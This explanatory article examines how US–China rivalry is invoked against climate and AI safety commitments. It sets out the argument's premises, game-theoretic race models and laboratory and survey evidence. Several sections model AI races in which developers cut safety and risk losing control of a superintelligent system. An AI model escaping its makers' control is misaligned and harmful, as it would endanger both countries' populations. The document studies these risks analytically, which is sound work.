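# US–China rivalry and the pressure against climate and AI safety commitments

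## What the rivalry argument claims

The rivalry argument is that a state should refuse a costly rule because a rival will not adopt it and will gain power as a result. American politicians and companies now make this argument mostly about China, and use it to oppose both limits on greenhouse gas emissions and safety requirements for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It goes back at least to 1997, when the US Senate, in the Byrd–Hagel resolution, opposed any climate treaty that left China and other developing countries without targets.

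President Donald Trump made the climate version of the argument on 20 January 2025, his inauguration day, as he signed an order taking the United States out of the Paris Agreement, under which countries set and report targets for cutting emissions. According to DW's *What does Trump exit from Paris climate agreement mean?* (2025), he said the country would not "sabotage our own industries while China pollutes with impunity".

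Trump applied the argument to AI in September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The next day, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

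China was one of several reasons given in both cases. Trump also called the Paris accord a "rip-off" and wanted to drill for more oil and gas. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he called the AI warnings "a hoax". His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that would hobble newer competitors. So a politician who invokes China might have refused the rule even if China did not exist. Whether rivalry causes the refusals is a separate question from whether the argument is any good.

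In the AI exchange, according to Garekar, Amodei wanted common standards among democratic governments and negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. He had not asked the United States to stop alone, but Trump assumed in his answer that slowing down meant giving up the lead.

### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. The rule slows or burdens the country that adopts it.
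2. The rival will not adopt it.
3. The lead that the country loses matters for power and is hard to regain.
4. Losing that lead is worse than the harm the rule would prevent.

The argument fails if any one of these is missing, though someone might still oppose the rule for other reasons. They are also matters of degree, which slogans about winning tend to obscure. Sacks puts the American lead in AI at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). If a testing rule delayed every new American model by one month and China continued at its own pace, the lead would shrink to between five and eight months. If China adopted the same rule, the lead would stay the same. Someone who accepts all of Sacks's numbers could still think that catching a dangerous model is worth a month's delay.

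Economists can assess the first premise by measuring compliance costs (the money, time or lost performance that a rule imposes) and, for climate policy, carbon leakage, which is the rise in emissions abroad that stricter policy at home causes. The best evidence on the second premise is which rules China has adopted on its own and which agreements it has made and kept. Experiments also help a little, since they can show whether people hold back when they expect the other side to do the same.

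The third premise concerns industrial history. Countries have tried to keep a lead, or take one from another country, in solar panels, batteries, electric cars and semiconductors, with different results.

The fourth is the hardest to test because it compares a loss of power with a harm that may never happen. Formal models can show how the answer changes with the size of the prize and the chance of disaster, but people have to supply those numbers, which depend partly on what they value. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave no numbers when he said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay by two American law professors. Alignment here means the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

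*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) breaks the argument into similar premises. Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, coined the phrase "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI. In Abiri's analysis, this belief assumes that speed produces a durable lead, that dropping rules speeds up AI development, and that the result is a net gain in security. These assumptions match the third, first and fourth premises above. None matches the second, because Abiri deliberately sets aside whether cooperation would be better and asks whether deregulation provides security even in a world of rivals.

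### Four terms

Hegemony is a position of leading power that lets one state shape the rules others live under. The United States had it in finance after the Second World War, when other countries tied their currencies to the dollar on terms Washington had largely written. The White House hopes for something similar in AI. It wrote in its 2025 AI Action Plan that whoever has the largest AI industry "will set global AI standards".

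Relative gains are what a state gains compared with its rival. Suppose a trade deal would make one country 3% richer and its rival 6% richer. Both would gain in absolute terms, but the first country's government might reject the deal because the rival would gain more, if it thinks it may one day have to fight that rival.

In a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safer makes its rival less safe, so both arm or accelerate. For example, one country builds missile defences because it fears an attack. Its neighbour then worries that its own missiles no longer deter anybody and builds more of them, even though neither country wanted a contest.

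Free riding means benefiting from something others provide without contributing to it. A dyke keeps every farm behind it dry, including one whose owner never helps repair it.

People who invoke China tend to conflate free riding with relative gains. In Trump's sentence about Paris, "pollutes with impunity" is a complaint that a country isn't doing its share, while "our own industries" is a worry about who ends up stronger. Free riding by a friend is annoying too. When Trump first announced a withdrawal from Paris in 2017, he blamed India as well as China, according to The Tribune's *Trump slams China as he pulls US out of Paris climate agreement*. A government can also discourage free riding, for instance by taxing carbon-heavy imports. Fear of relative gains is harder to resolve, since a deal that helps both sides may still help the rival more.

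### Why emissions and AI are different problems

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from Ohio or Hebei. The gas also accumulates, and its concentration will reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). At the current rate, emissions will use up the remaining carbon budget for staying under 1.5°C of warming in less than four years. The harm builds slowly, and everyone shares it, though not equally. A country that pays to cut its emissions gets only a small part of the benefit, so it has an incentive to free ride on other countries' cuts.

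China produces 32% of the world's yearly carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and the United States 13%, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The Global Carbon Project expects emissions in 2026 to be 0.9% lower than in 2025 for China and 1.3% lower for the United States. But the United States has emitted more over time. *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026) calculates that, including deforestation and other land use, the United States has emitted 542 billion tonnes since 1850, roughly a fifth of the world's total, and China 336 billion, about an eighth. An American politician who wants to blame China will therefore quote the yearly figures, while a Chinese diplomat will quote the historical ones.

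Much of the benefit of AI goes to whoever owns it. A country with better models can use them to find holes in an enemy's computer networks or to make its own companies more productive, and it can deny those models to others. Relative gains therefore matter much more for AI than for emissions. But some of the risks are shared. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, argued to Lindsay in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that neither Washington nor Beijing wants powerful models in the hands of terrorists or hackers. Arbel and Tokson add the possibility of a system more capable than its makers that nobody has learned to control. Such a system would endanger both countries almost regardless of which one ran it.

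The United States is stronger in hardware. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them using Dutch machines. China relies increasingly on its own suppliers, such as Huawei. Graylin estimates that Nvidia's H200, which is not its newest chip, performs about twice as well as what Huawei is building, but the Chinese government declined to buy it because it wanted a home market for Chinese chips. Graylin also puts American spending on AI at more than a trillion dollars a year, against 50 to 80 billion in China. These are round numbers from a podcast, but the size of the gap suggests that the United States has more compute, the processing power used to train and run models.

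The second premise matters more for AI than for climate. If the United States cuts emissions alone, global emissions still fall by most of that amount, with increases elsewhere offsetting the rest, but slowing its AI companies alone may make the world no safer if a less careful developer takes the lead.

Carbon leakage means that stricter climate policy at home raises emissions abroad. AI knowledge leaks too, but from the leader to the followers, so slowing the leader may also slow the followers. If so, American restraint would slow China a bit even if Beijing never agreed to anything.

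The United States and China together account for 45% of yearly fossil emissions, so a deal between them would leave out more than half. In frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, a deal between the two governments would cover most of the important companies.

### Who believes what

The first group thinks that losing to China is the greater danger. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said in 2025 that the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Supporters of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws used the same reasoning. Vice President J.D. Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Arbel and Tokson, who collect these statements, point out that the view isn't only Republican. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats,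 has said that a country that falls behind China on AI "will fall behind everywhere".

The commentator James Pethokoukis (2026) makes the case in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* by asking readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful chatbot in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. Most Americans would have found that alarming. But the scenario is about a country that starts far behind, and a rule that delayed today's leader by a month or two would not put it in that position unless the third premise held in a strong form, where a small slip becomes permanent.

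A serious argument for the strong form concerns recursive self-improvement. An AI system good enough to improve itself could compound a small lead very quickly, and a rival six months behind might never catch up. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns to research usually diminish, and that chips, factories and electricity will eventually determine how fast AI improves. Their answer is a forecast about a fast-changing technology, so it can't be relied on too heavily. If it is wrong, the advantage of coming first is much larger, and so is the danger of coming first with a system that nobody can control.

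Arbel and Tokson belong to the second group, along with Abiri and Graylin, who regard the race as overstated or self-defeating. Their best evidence is that competitors can copy AI advances. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities. Competitors had learned from o1's release that the approach worked, and that was apparently enough for them to start developing their own versions. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of training their models on outputs from its own, obtained through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and skills that can't be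 downloaded. So the third premise may well hold for chipmaking machines but not for AI models.

They also think that talk of a race helps to create one. Each government reads the other's spending as a threat and spends more, which is the security dilemma again. This is plausible, but it would be hard to show that the talk drives the spending, because both governments would have commercial reasons to invest anyway.

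Graylin thinks the second premise, "If we slow down, China won't," is false because China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States or Europe does. Chinese developers must get a model certified before release, and the Cyberspace Administration of China has checked more than 700 models. Developers must also label AI-generated material, and they face liability for harm. Graylin thinks these rules have not slowed them much. His argument is a good reply to the belief that China leaves AI unregulated, but a weaker one to concerns about frontier AI in particular, since the Chinese checks cover political messaging as well as safety, and censoring chatbots does not commit a government to building them more slowly.

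On the first premise, Abiri argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and points to the car industry, where environmental standards came before Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD. Abiri also notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. It is unclear whether the findings apply to a testing requirement for AI models.

A third group accepts the rivalry and wants to use it to support the commitments. When Trump left the Paris Agreement, Li Shuo of the Asia Society told DW that the decision would make it harder for the United States to compete in solar power and electric cars: "China stands to win, and the US risks lagging further behind." This reverses the first premise, because the climate commitment now strengthens the country that keeps it. The idea has some support in Global Carbon Project figures, which show that half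 of the emissions the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles are avoided in China.

Some people now make a similar argument about AI. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), a news summary on ChinaTechNews.com, describes an argument that American rules would make the United States safer from cyberattacks and weapons development and would also hold China back, since Chinese progress depends so much on American progress. Arbel and Tokson want the United States to lead by selling the most reliable and safest AI. The comparison with clean energy is limited, though. A solar panel cuts emissions regardless of who builds it or why, and its buyer gets cheap electricity. The buyer of a safer AI model gets some of the benefit, through fewer errors and break-ins, but most of the protection against a catastrophe goes to people who didn't pay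 for it.

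## Formal models of restraint between rivals

Game theorists model rivalry by listing each side's options and how much each side values every combination of choices. They then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. Because game theorists mostly invent the values, the models aren't forecasts. But they show what someone has to believe for the rivalry argument to follow, and fairly small changes in those beliefs can shift the equilibrium from a race to mutual restraint.

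### A game about emissions

Suppose that each of two states can cut its emissions. A cut lowers the payoff of the state that makes it by 3, and the milder climate raises each state's payoff by 4. A state that counts only its own gains will cut even if its rival does nothing, since it ends up 1 better off (4 − 3). The rival gains 4 without cutting, but this does not change the first state's decision.

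If the state minds its rival's gains, it subtracts w times the rival's gain from its own. At w = 0 it doesn't care, and at w = 1 a gain for the rival hurts as much as an equal gain at home helps. Cutting alone is now worth 1 − 4w, which is negative once w passes 0.25, so even a fairly mild dislike of its rival's success is enough to make a state refuse to cut first.

If both cut, each gets the benefit of two cuts and pays for one, a gain of 8 − 3 = 5. After subtracting w times the rival's 5, the deal is worth 5(1 − w), which stays positive until w reaches 1. For every w between 0.25 and 1, then, the state refuses to cut alone and still wants a mutual cut. Here is what each outcome is worth to it with no rivalry and at w = 0.5:

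| Who cuts | Value at w = 0 | Value at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 2.5 |
| Only the rival | 4 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state | 1 | −1 |

At w = 0.5 the state does better by not cutting, whatever the rival does. It gets 3.5 rather than 2.5 if the rival cuts, and 0 rather than −1 if the rival doesn't. The rival faces the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by not cutting even though both would get more if both cut (2.5 each) than if neither did (0 each).

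A promise alone won't sustain such a deal, because each side gains 4w − 1 by cheating. At w = 0.5, the gain is 1. If the rival responds by ending its own cuts, the cheater then loses 2.5 in every later year, and that threat is probably enough to deter cheating. At w = 0.9, the gain from cheating is 2.6 and the deal is worth only 0.5 a year, so it would take more than five years of lost cooperation to outweigh the gain. Fierce rivals can still benefit from a deal, but they need much stronger enforcement, such as tariffs on a cheater's exports.

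The rivalry argument is therefore a strong objection to cutting alone but a weak one to a reciprocal, enforceable cut. A state in this game would reject the reciprocal cut only if it minded its rival's gain at least as much as it valued its own.

The game's benefit of 4 to each state is a generous assumption about how much a state gains from its own cuts. If the benefit were 2 to each state, a state that cut alone would lose 1 even at w = 0, while a mutual cut would still bring each state 1. Free riding would then create a prisoner's dilemma even without rivalry. A refusal to act alone is therefore weak evidence that a government cares about relative gains.

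### When relative gains block a deal

Political scientists debated relative gains in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In his 1988 article "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation", Joseph Grieco argued that states value a deal less when it favours a partner they may one day have to fight. In his formula, a state subtracts from its own gain k times the gap between its partner's gain and its own. Cutting alone in the emissions game leaves a gap of 3, so the state refuses once k exceeds one third, which is the same threshold as w = 0.25 in different units. A mutual cut leaves no gap, so k does not reduce its value.

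Grieco's states reject uneven deals. In the earlier trade deal, the country that gains 3% to its rival's 6% refuses if k is above 1, but it would accept if the rival transferred 1.5 points to equalize the gains. On this view, states can often bargain over relative gains, and a government that cites them should be able to name the terms it would accept.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the problem is worst with exactly two states and fades as others join. Suppose a trade deal gives each of two partners a gain of 5 and a third state nothing. If a partner compares itself with the average of the other two, it subtracts only 2.5w from its own gain of 5, so the deal is attractive even at w = 1. States that stay out of such deals fall behind the ones that make them.

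Snidal's argument suits trade better than climate. If two of three states cut their emissions, the third gets a benefit of 8 without making any cuts, which leaves it better off than either partner. For each partner, the average gain of the other two states is now 6.5, and the deal stops being attractive at w = 0.77 instead of 1. Free-riding by other countries is a real problem for a deal between the United States and China, since most emissions come from elsewhere.

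Also in 1991, Robert Powell asked where a number like w comes from. In his model, states don't value relative gains in themselves, and care about them only when a rival could turn an advantage into military force and benefit from using it. If the losses from war would far exceed anything it could win, states can safely accept their absolute gains.

This is the most useful of the three positions for comparing climate with AI. Nuclear weapons make war between the United States and China ruinous, so a few years of cheaper steel probably would not let either one conquer the other. An AI system that could disable the other side's nuclear weapons might. The same two governments could therefore reasonably have a low w in climate negotiations and a high w in AI negotiations.

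### Racing on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how an AI race could itself cause a disaster, whereas the worst outcome in the emissions game is that nobody cuts. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

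Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is no better than a disaster.

When everyone can see how far ahead the leader is, the leader's equilibrium safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader picks a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5 instead, the leader picks 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

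The follower's incentives explain this. When the leader's safety is 0.6, the follower has to drop to 0.3 to draw level, which gives it a 30% chance of a prize worth 1. If it stays back, it has a 60% chance of receiving 0.5, the value to it of the leader's success. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the follower has no reason to cut its safety. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do so. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the same lead would allow complete safety.

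Governments can reduce the effect of enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a promise by every competitor to give away part of the winnings. If the winner gave half to causes that everyone valued as much as their own profits, an enmity of 1 would have the same effect as an enmity of 0.5, and the leader in the example would double its safety level. But the winner might be too powerful for anyone to hold it to the promise, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

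The strangest result concerns information. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows how capable anybody is, itself included, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the risk of disaster at zero. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%. If both know everything, it is 42%. A team that knows nothing gives up a definite amount of safety for a slightly better chance of winning, which is a poor trade. Two teams that can see they are neck and neck know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. (At low enmity, when taking risks matters more than skill, open information can be safer than private.)

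That model is not enough to conclude that secrecy makes AI safer, because its teams choose once and never react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model in which two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of play. Among these, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and restraint is the only one when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can occur.

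In the newer model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. Teams in the older model use knowledge of a rival's position to judge how much risk they need to take to win, while firms in the newer one use it to check whether the rival is still holding back. Washington and Beijing have years to react to each other, so the newer model seems closer to their situation on this point, although its players are firms that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries but don't show that they do.

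### Pausing or racing towards superintelligence

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at practically all economically relevant work. Pausing here means putting safety first. Someone eventually develops superintelligence even if both states pause, so pausing is milder than a permanent ban. Two of the seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

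The outcome depends on four variables. The first is the capability gap between the states. The second is the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (winner takes all). The third is technological uncertainty, σ, which measures how far a lead falls short of guaranteeing victory. The fourth is C, the harm from losing control of the AI. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, so when W = 1, victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −C.

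In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races gains speed but, if it wins, has a 15% chance of losing control. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. Respondents to one survey put the combined chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at 31%, while median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. The 15% is therefore a judgement that falls between these estimates.

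The model has four possible outcomes: both states pause, both race, only the laggard races, or the two face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if the other is restrained but races if it doubts that the other will be. The laggard races alone when the leader is confident enough to be careful and the laggard sees cutting corners as its only chance.

Putting numbers into their formulas shows where the lines fall:

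| Situation | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level race, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | Trust dilemma |
| Same, with a smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 | Trust dilemma |
| Same as the first, with more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 | Trust dilemma |
| Same as the first, with a lead of 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | Only the laggard races |

In the first row, a state will pause when its rival has paused only if it thinks the drop from defeat to catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. To pause while the rival races, it has to think the drop is almost nine times as large. Anyone who believes that AI could kill everybody, and that this would be enormously worse than a world run from Beijing, would pause in both cases. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are about equally bad, so that C is close to zero, will race in every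 row.

A smaller prize and more uncertainty both make pausing easier. In a level race, the states might hold back if they trusted each other. With a lead of 0.2, the obstacle is the laggard, which keeps racing until C passes 3.6, while the leader pauses once C passes 1.4 whether or not it trusts its rival. Under this model, if the United States is the leader, it could take more care than its politicians tend to assume, and it should worry about whether China sees corner-cutting as a way to catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

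One questionable feature of the model is that the 15% sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If racing carried a 5% risk, it would also gain less speed, and in the first row the trust dilemma would shrink to values of C between about 2.9 and 5.2. A safer race would therefore make it harder to get two states to hold back together, but easier to get one to hold back alone. In reality, a government might gain a lot of speed for a little extra risk, or a little speed for a lot of extra risk, and nobody knows which.

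Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise how harmful losing control would be, which would move the world down the table's columns towards restraint. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and official actions from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so perceptions in Washington have not moved only towards greater concern.

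### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma that people who think an AI race is inevitable usually have in mind. It tries to show this from the racers' own assumptions. Someone who wants the United States to build superintelligence first must believe that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this.

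But if an AI system could defeat any army, they argue, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished, and Washington would have the same reason to attack a Chinese one. Winning the race would also be dangerous for the winner. The system could defeat its owner's army if control failed, and whoever ran it would have decisive power over their own compatriots, which would threaten the democracy it was meant to defend.

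Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. Racing against a restrained rival means giving up 10 to get 2, so the only reason to race is fear that the other side will. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. For this reason, they think imperfect verification could be enough.

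The one-in-nine figure depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth 3, the state would need to be more than 50% confident. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. A president who expects to win, keep control and avoid a war would rank the outcomes that way. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, a realist government builds superintelligence because it sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, but a 20% chance that China builds the system if it doesn't. An agreement that brought the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse the decision.

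*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which the AI arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) In the model, each country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry much as w did in the emissions game. Making AI safer slows the growth of capability, so each country cuts safety to the minimum, whatever the other does.

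The formula contains no term for disaster, and its results depend mostly on that omission. Suppose that racing adds 1 to a country's capability and pausing adds nothing. A country then gains 1 by racing whatever its rival does, even at ψ = 0, when there is no rivalry. If both race, each ends up with 1 − ψ, against 0 if both pause. So when ψ is below 1, both countries prefer the mutual race, and there is no dilemma. A dilemma arises only if ψ is above 1 or the payoffs include the harm that the formula omits. The laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise has payoffs that favour mutual recklessness in each round until the accumulated risk of disaster is included.

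Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by saying that defeat is an immediate danger and misaligned AI is a future one. That may well describe how governments think, but it is a weak reason for them to keep thinking that way. The claim that competition forces everyone to race is also partly an assumption of the formula.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the RAND research institute, contains both games. It assigns a value, A, to being first, a smaller value, B, to being second, and a cost, c, to both countries if either accelerates. Suppose A is 10, B is 2, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. That increase is worth 2, a quarter of the difference between A and B. If c is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above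 2, mutual caution is also an equilibrium, and the problem is one of trust. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root similarly finds that adding cumulative risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

So the argument over which game the two powers are playing is largely about the size of c compared with the prize. This is the fourth premise of the rivalry argument in formal terms. Game theory can't determine c, but it can show that someone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma has already taken a view on how bad an AI disaster would be for their own country.

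### Which assumptions produce the race

In the RAND model, even if c were as high as 1,000, each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because one reckless country inflicts the full harm on both and the other's caution protects neither. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that the danger depends on who wins, so a careful state that stays ahead makes the world safer. Unlike the RAND model, theirs therefore allows for a state that pauses whatever its rival does.

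The choice between these assumptions matters a great deal for policy. If the disaster would come from the most powerful system, restraint by the leader does some good on its own, but if any sufficiently advanced system could cause it, a single careless developer could bring it about even when the leader shows restraint.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a range of conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", where states race even though they expect a net loss from doing so. They race because following would be worse than leading, and no state believes it can stay out. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because promising to pause does not change the payoffs.

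That conclusion depends on each state taking the other's racing as given. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no country is bound to race, and that a country is much less likely to race if its rival is holding back. If they are right, a government that speeds up because it assumes China will do so may create the race it feared. This is to be expected in a trust dilemma, where mutual restraint and racing are both stable and each side's beliefs about the other determine which one occurs. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, China would want to race whether or not the United States held back.

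The prospects for restraint also depend on how long the race is expected to last. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whatever strategy seems most successful. In a short race where skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, private and common interests conflict only if the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Below that range everyone does better by taking the risk, and above it developers become careful without any rules. When the prize is far off, the steady income along the way matters more, and careful developers do better against reckless ones. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that when countries choose repeatedly, caution is easier to sustain if it brings good returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years will therefore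 see less room for cooperation than someone who expects it in twenty, even if they agree about everything else.

### What disappears when a state is one player

Most of these models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies. But several US companies are racing one another as well as China, and more racers usually means more danger. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five when enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 2 and every team knows the others' capabilities. A treaty between two governments would leave much of that risk in place unless each government also restrained its own companies.

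Roussel and colleagues list as one limit of their work that a president who faces an election within four years may make short-term choices that are bad for the country in the long run. A slump in technology shares next month matters much more to a politician than a decade of safer AI that starts after they leave office.

The emissions game shows that treating a country as a single player can be misleading. Suppose that one industry bears the whole cost of 3, gets only 1 of the 4 in benefits from each country's cut, and has enough allies in the legislature to block any bill. The industry would lose 2 if its country cut alone and 1 if both countries cut, so it blocks both policies, even though a mutual cut would gain the country as a whole 5. Some political scientists think that domestic fights of this kind explain climate policy better than free riding does.

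From outside, a country with such an industry looks the same as one with a w of 0.5, because both refuse to cut alone and can point to China as the reason. Their responses would differ if the rival offered to match the cut under terms that either side could enforce. The country worried about its rival would accept, but the industry would still refuse.

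## Laboratory and survey experiments

The models in the previous section rest on assumptions about how each side will respond to its rival. Experimenters can check some of these assumptions by paying people to compete in a simple race, or by giving randomly assigned groups of voters different information about foreign countries and comparing their answers.

### A laboratory race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned one of the race models into an online game. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and used data from 338 of them in the main analysis. Each player ran an imaginary company racing another player's company for "technological supremacy", with no mention of AI in the instructions.

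In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 2.4 units per round instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

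Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that chance.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, each earns on average about 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Both players earn much more by always choosing Safe in the 60% and 90% groups, but this mutual caution is fragile because a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who never makes one. Even in the 90% group, that one choice would raise a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

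Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to affect how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their attitude to risk made no detectable difference.

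The researchers added the 10% group later, after noticing that people weren't playing as the model had predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which was significantly more in a simple comparison, but not after controlling for the players' backgrounds and attitudes to risk. The groups also weren't closely matched, since South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

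The paper's main findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after their registered predictions had failed. The clearest pattern is that people copied their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just chosen it. People would behave this way in a trust dilemma, but they also tend to copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and in only one version of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated pattern was reversed, with those in the lead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. These are all correlations, because each move depends on everything both players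 did earlier in the race.

Two features of the design limit what the game can show about AI. Players risked only their own losses, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both sides, and sharing the risk might make people either more or less careful. The game also had no comparison group of people who developed the technology without a competitor, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

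### Voters and foreign emissions

In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) gathered polls from 26 countries and found that most people wanted their own country to act on climate change whatever others did. In a 2009 poll, 76% of Americans said the United States should do as much as it could even if other countries did less. Politicians who cite China, by contrast, often imply that voters won't make sacrifices that other countries avoid.

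Nine American surveys between 2002 and 2013 included the option of cutting emissions only if both industrialized countries and developing ones such as China and India did so, which is close to the Senate's position in the Byrd–Hagel resolution. On average, 9% of people with an opinion chose this option, while 80% wanted to cut emissions regardless.

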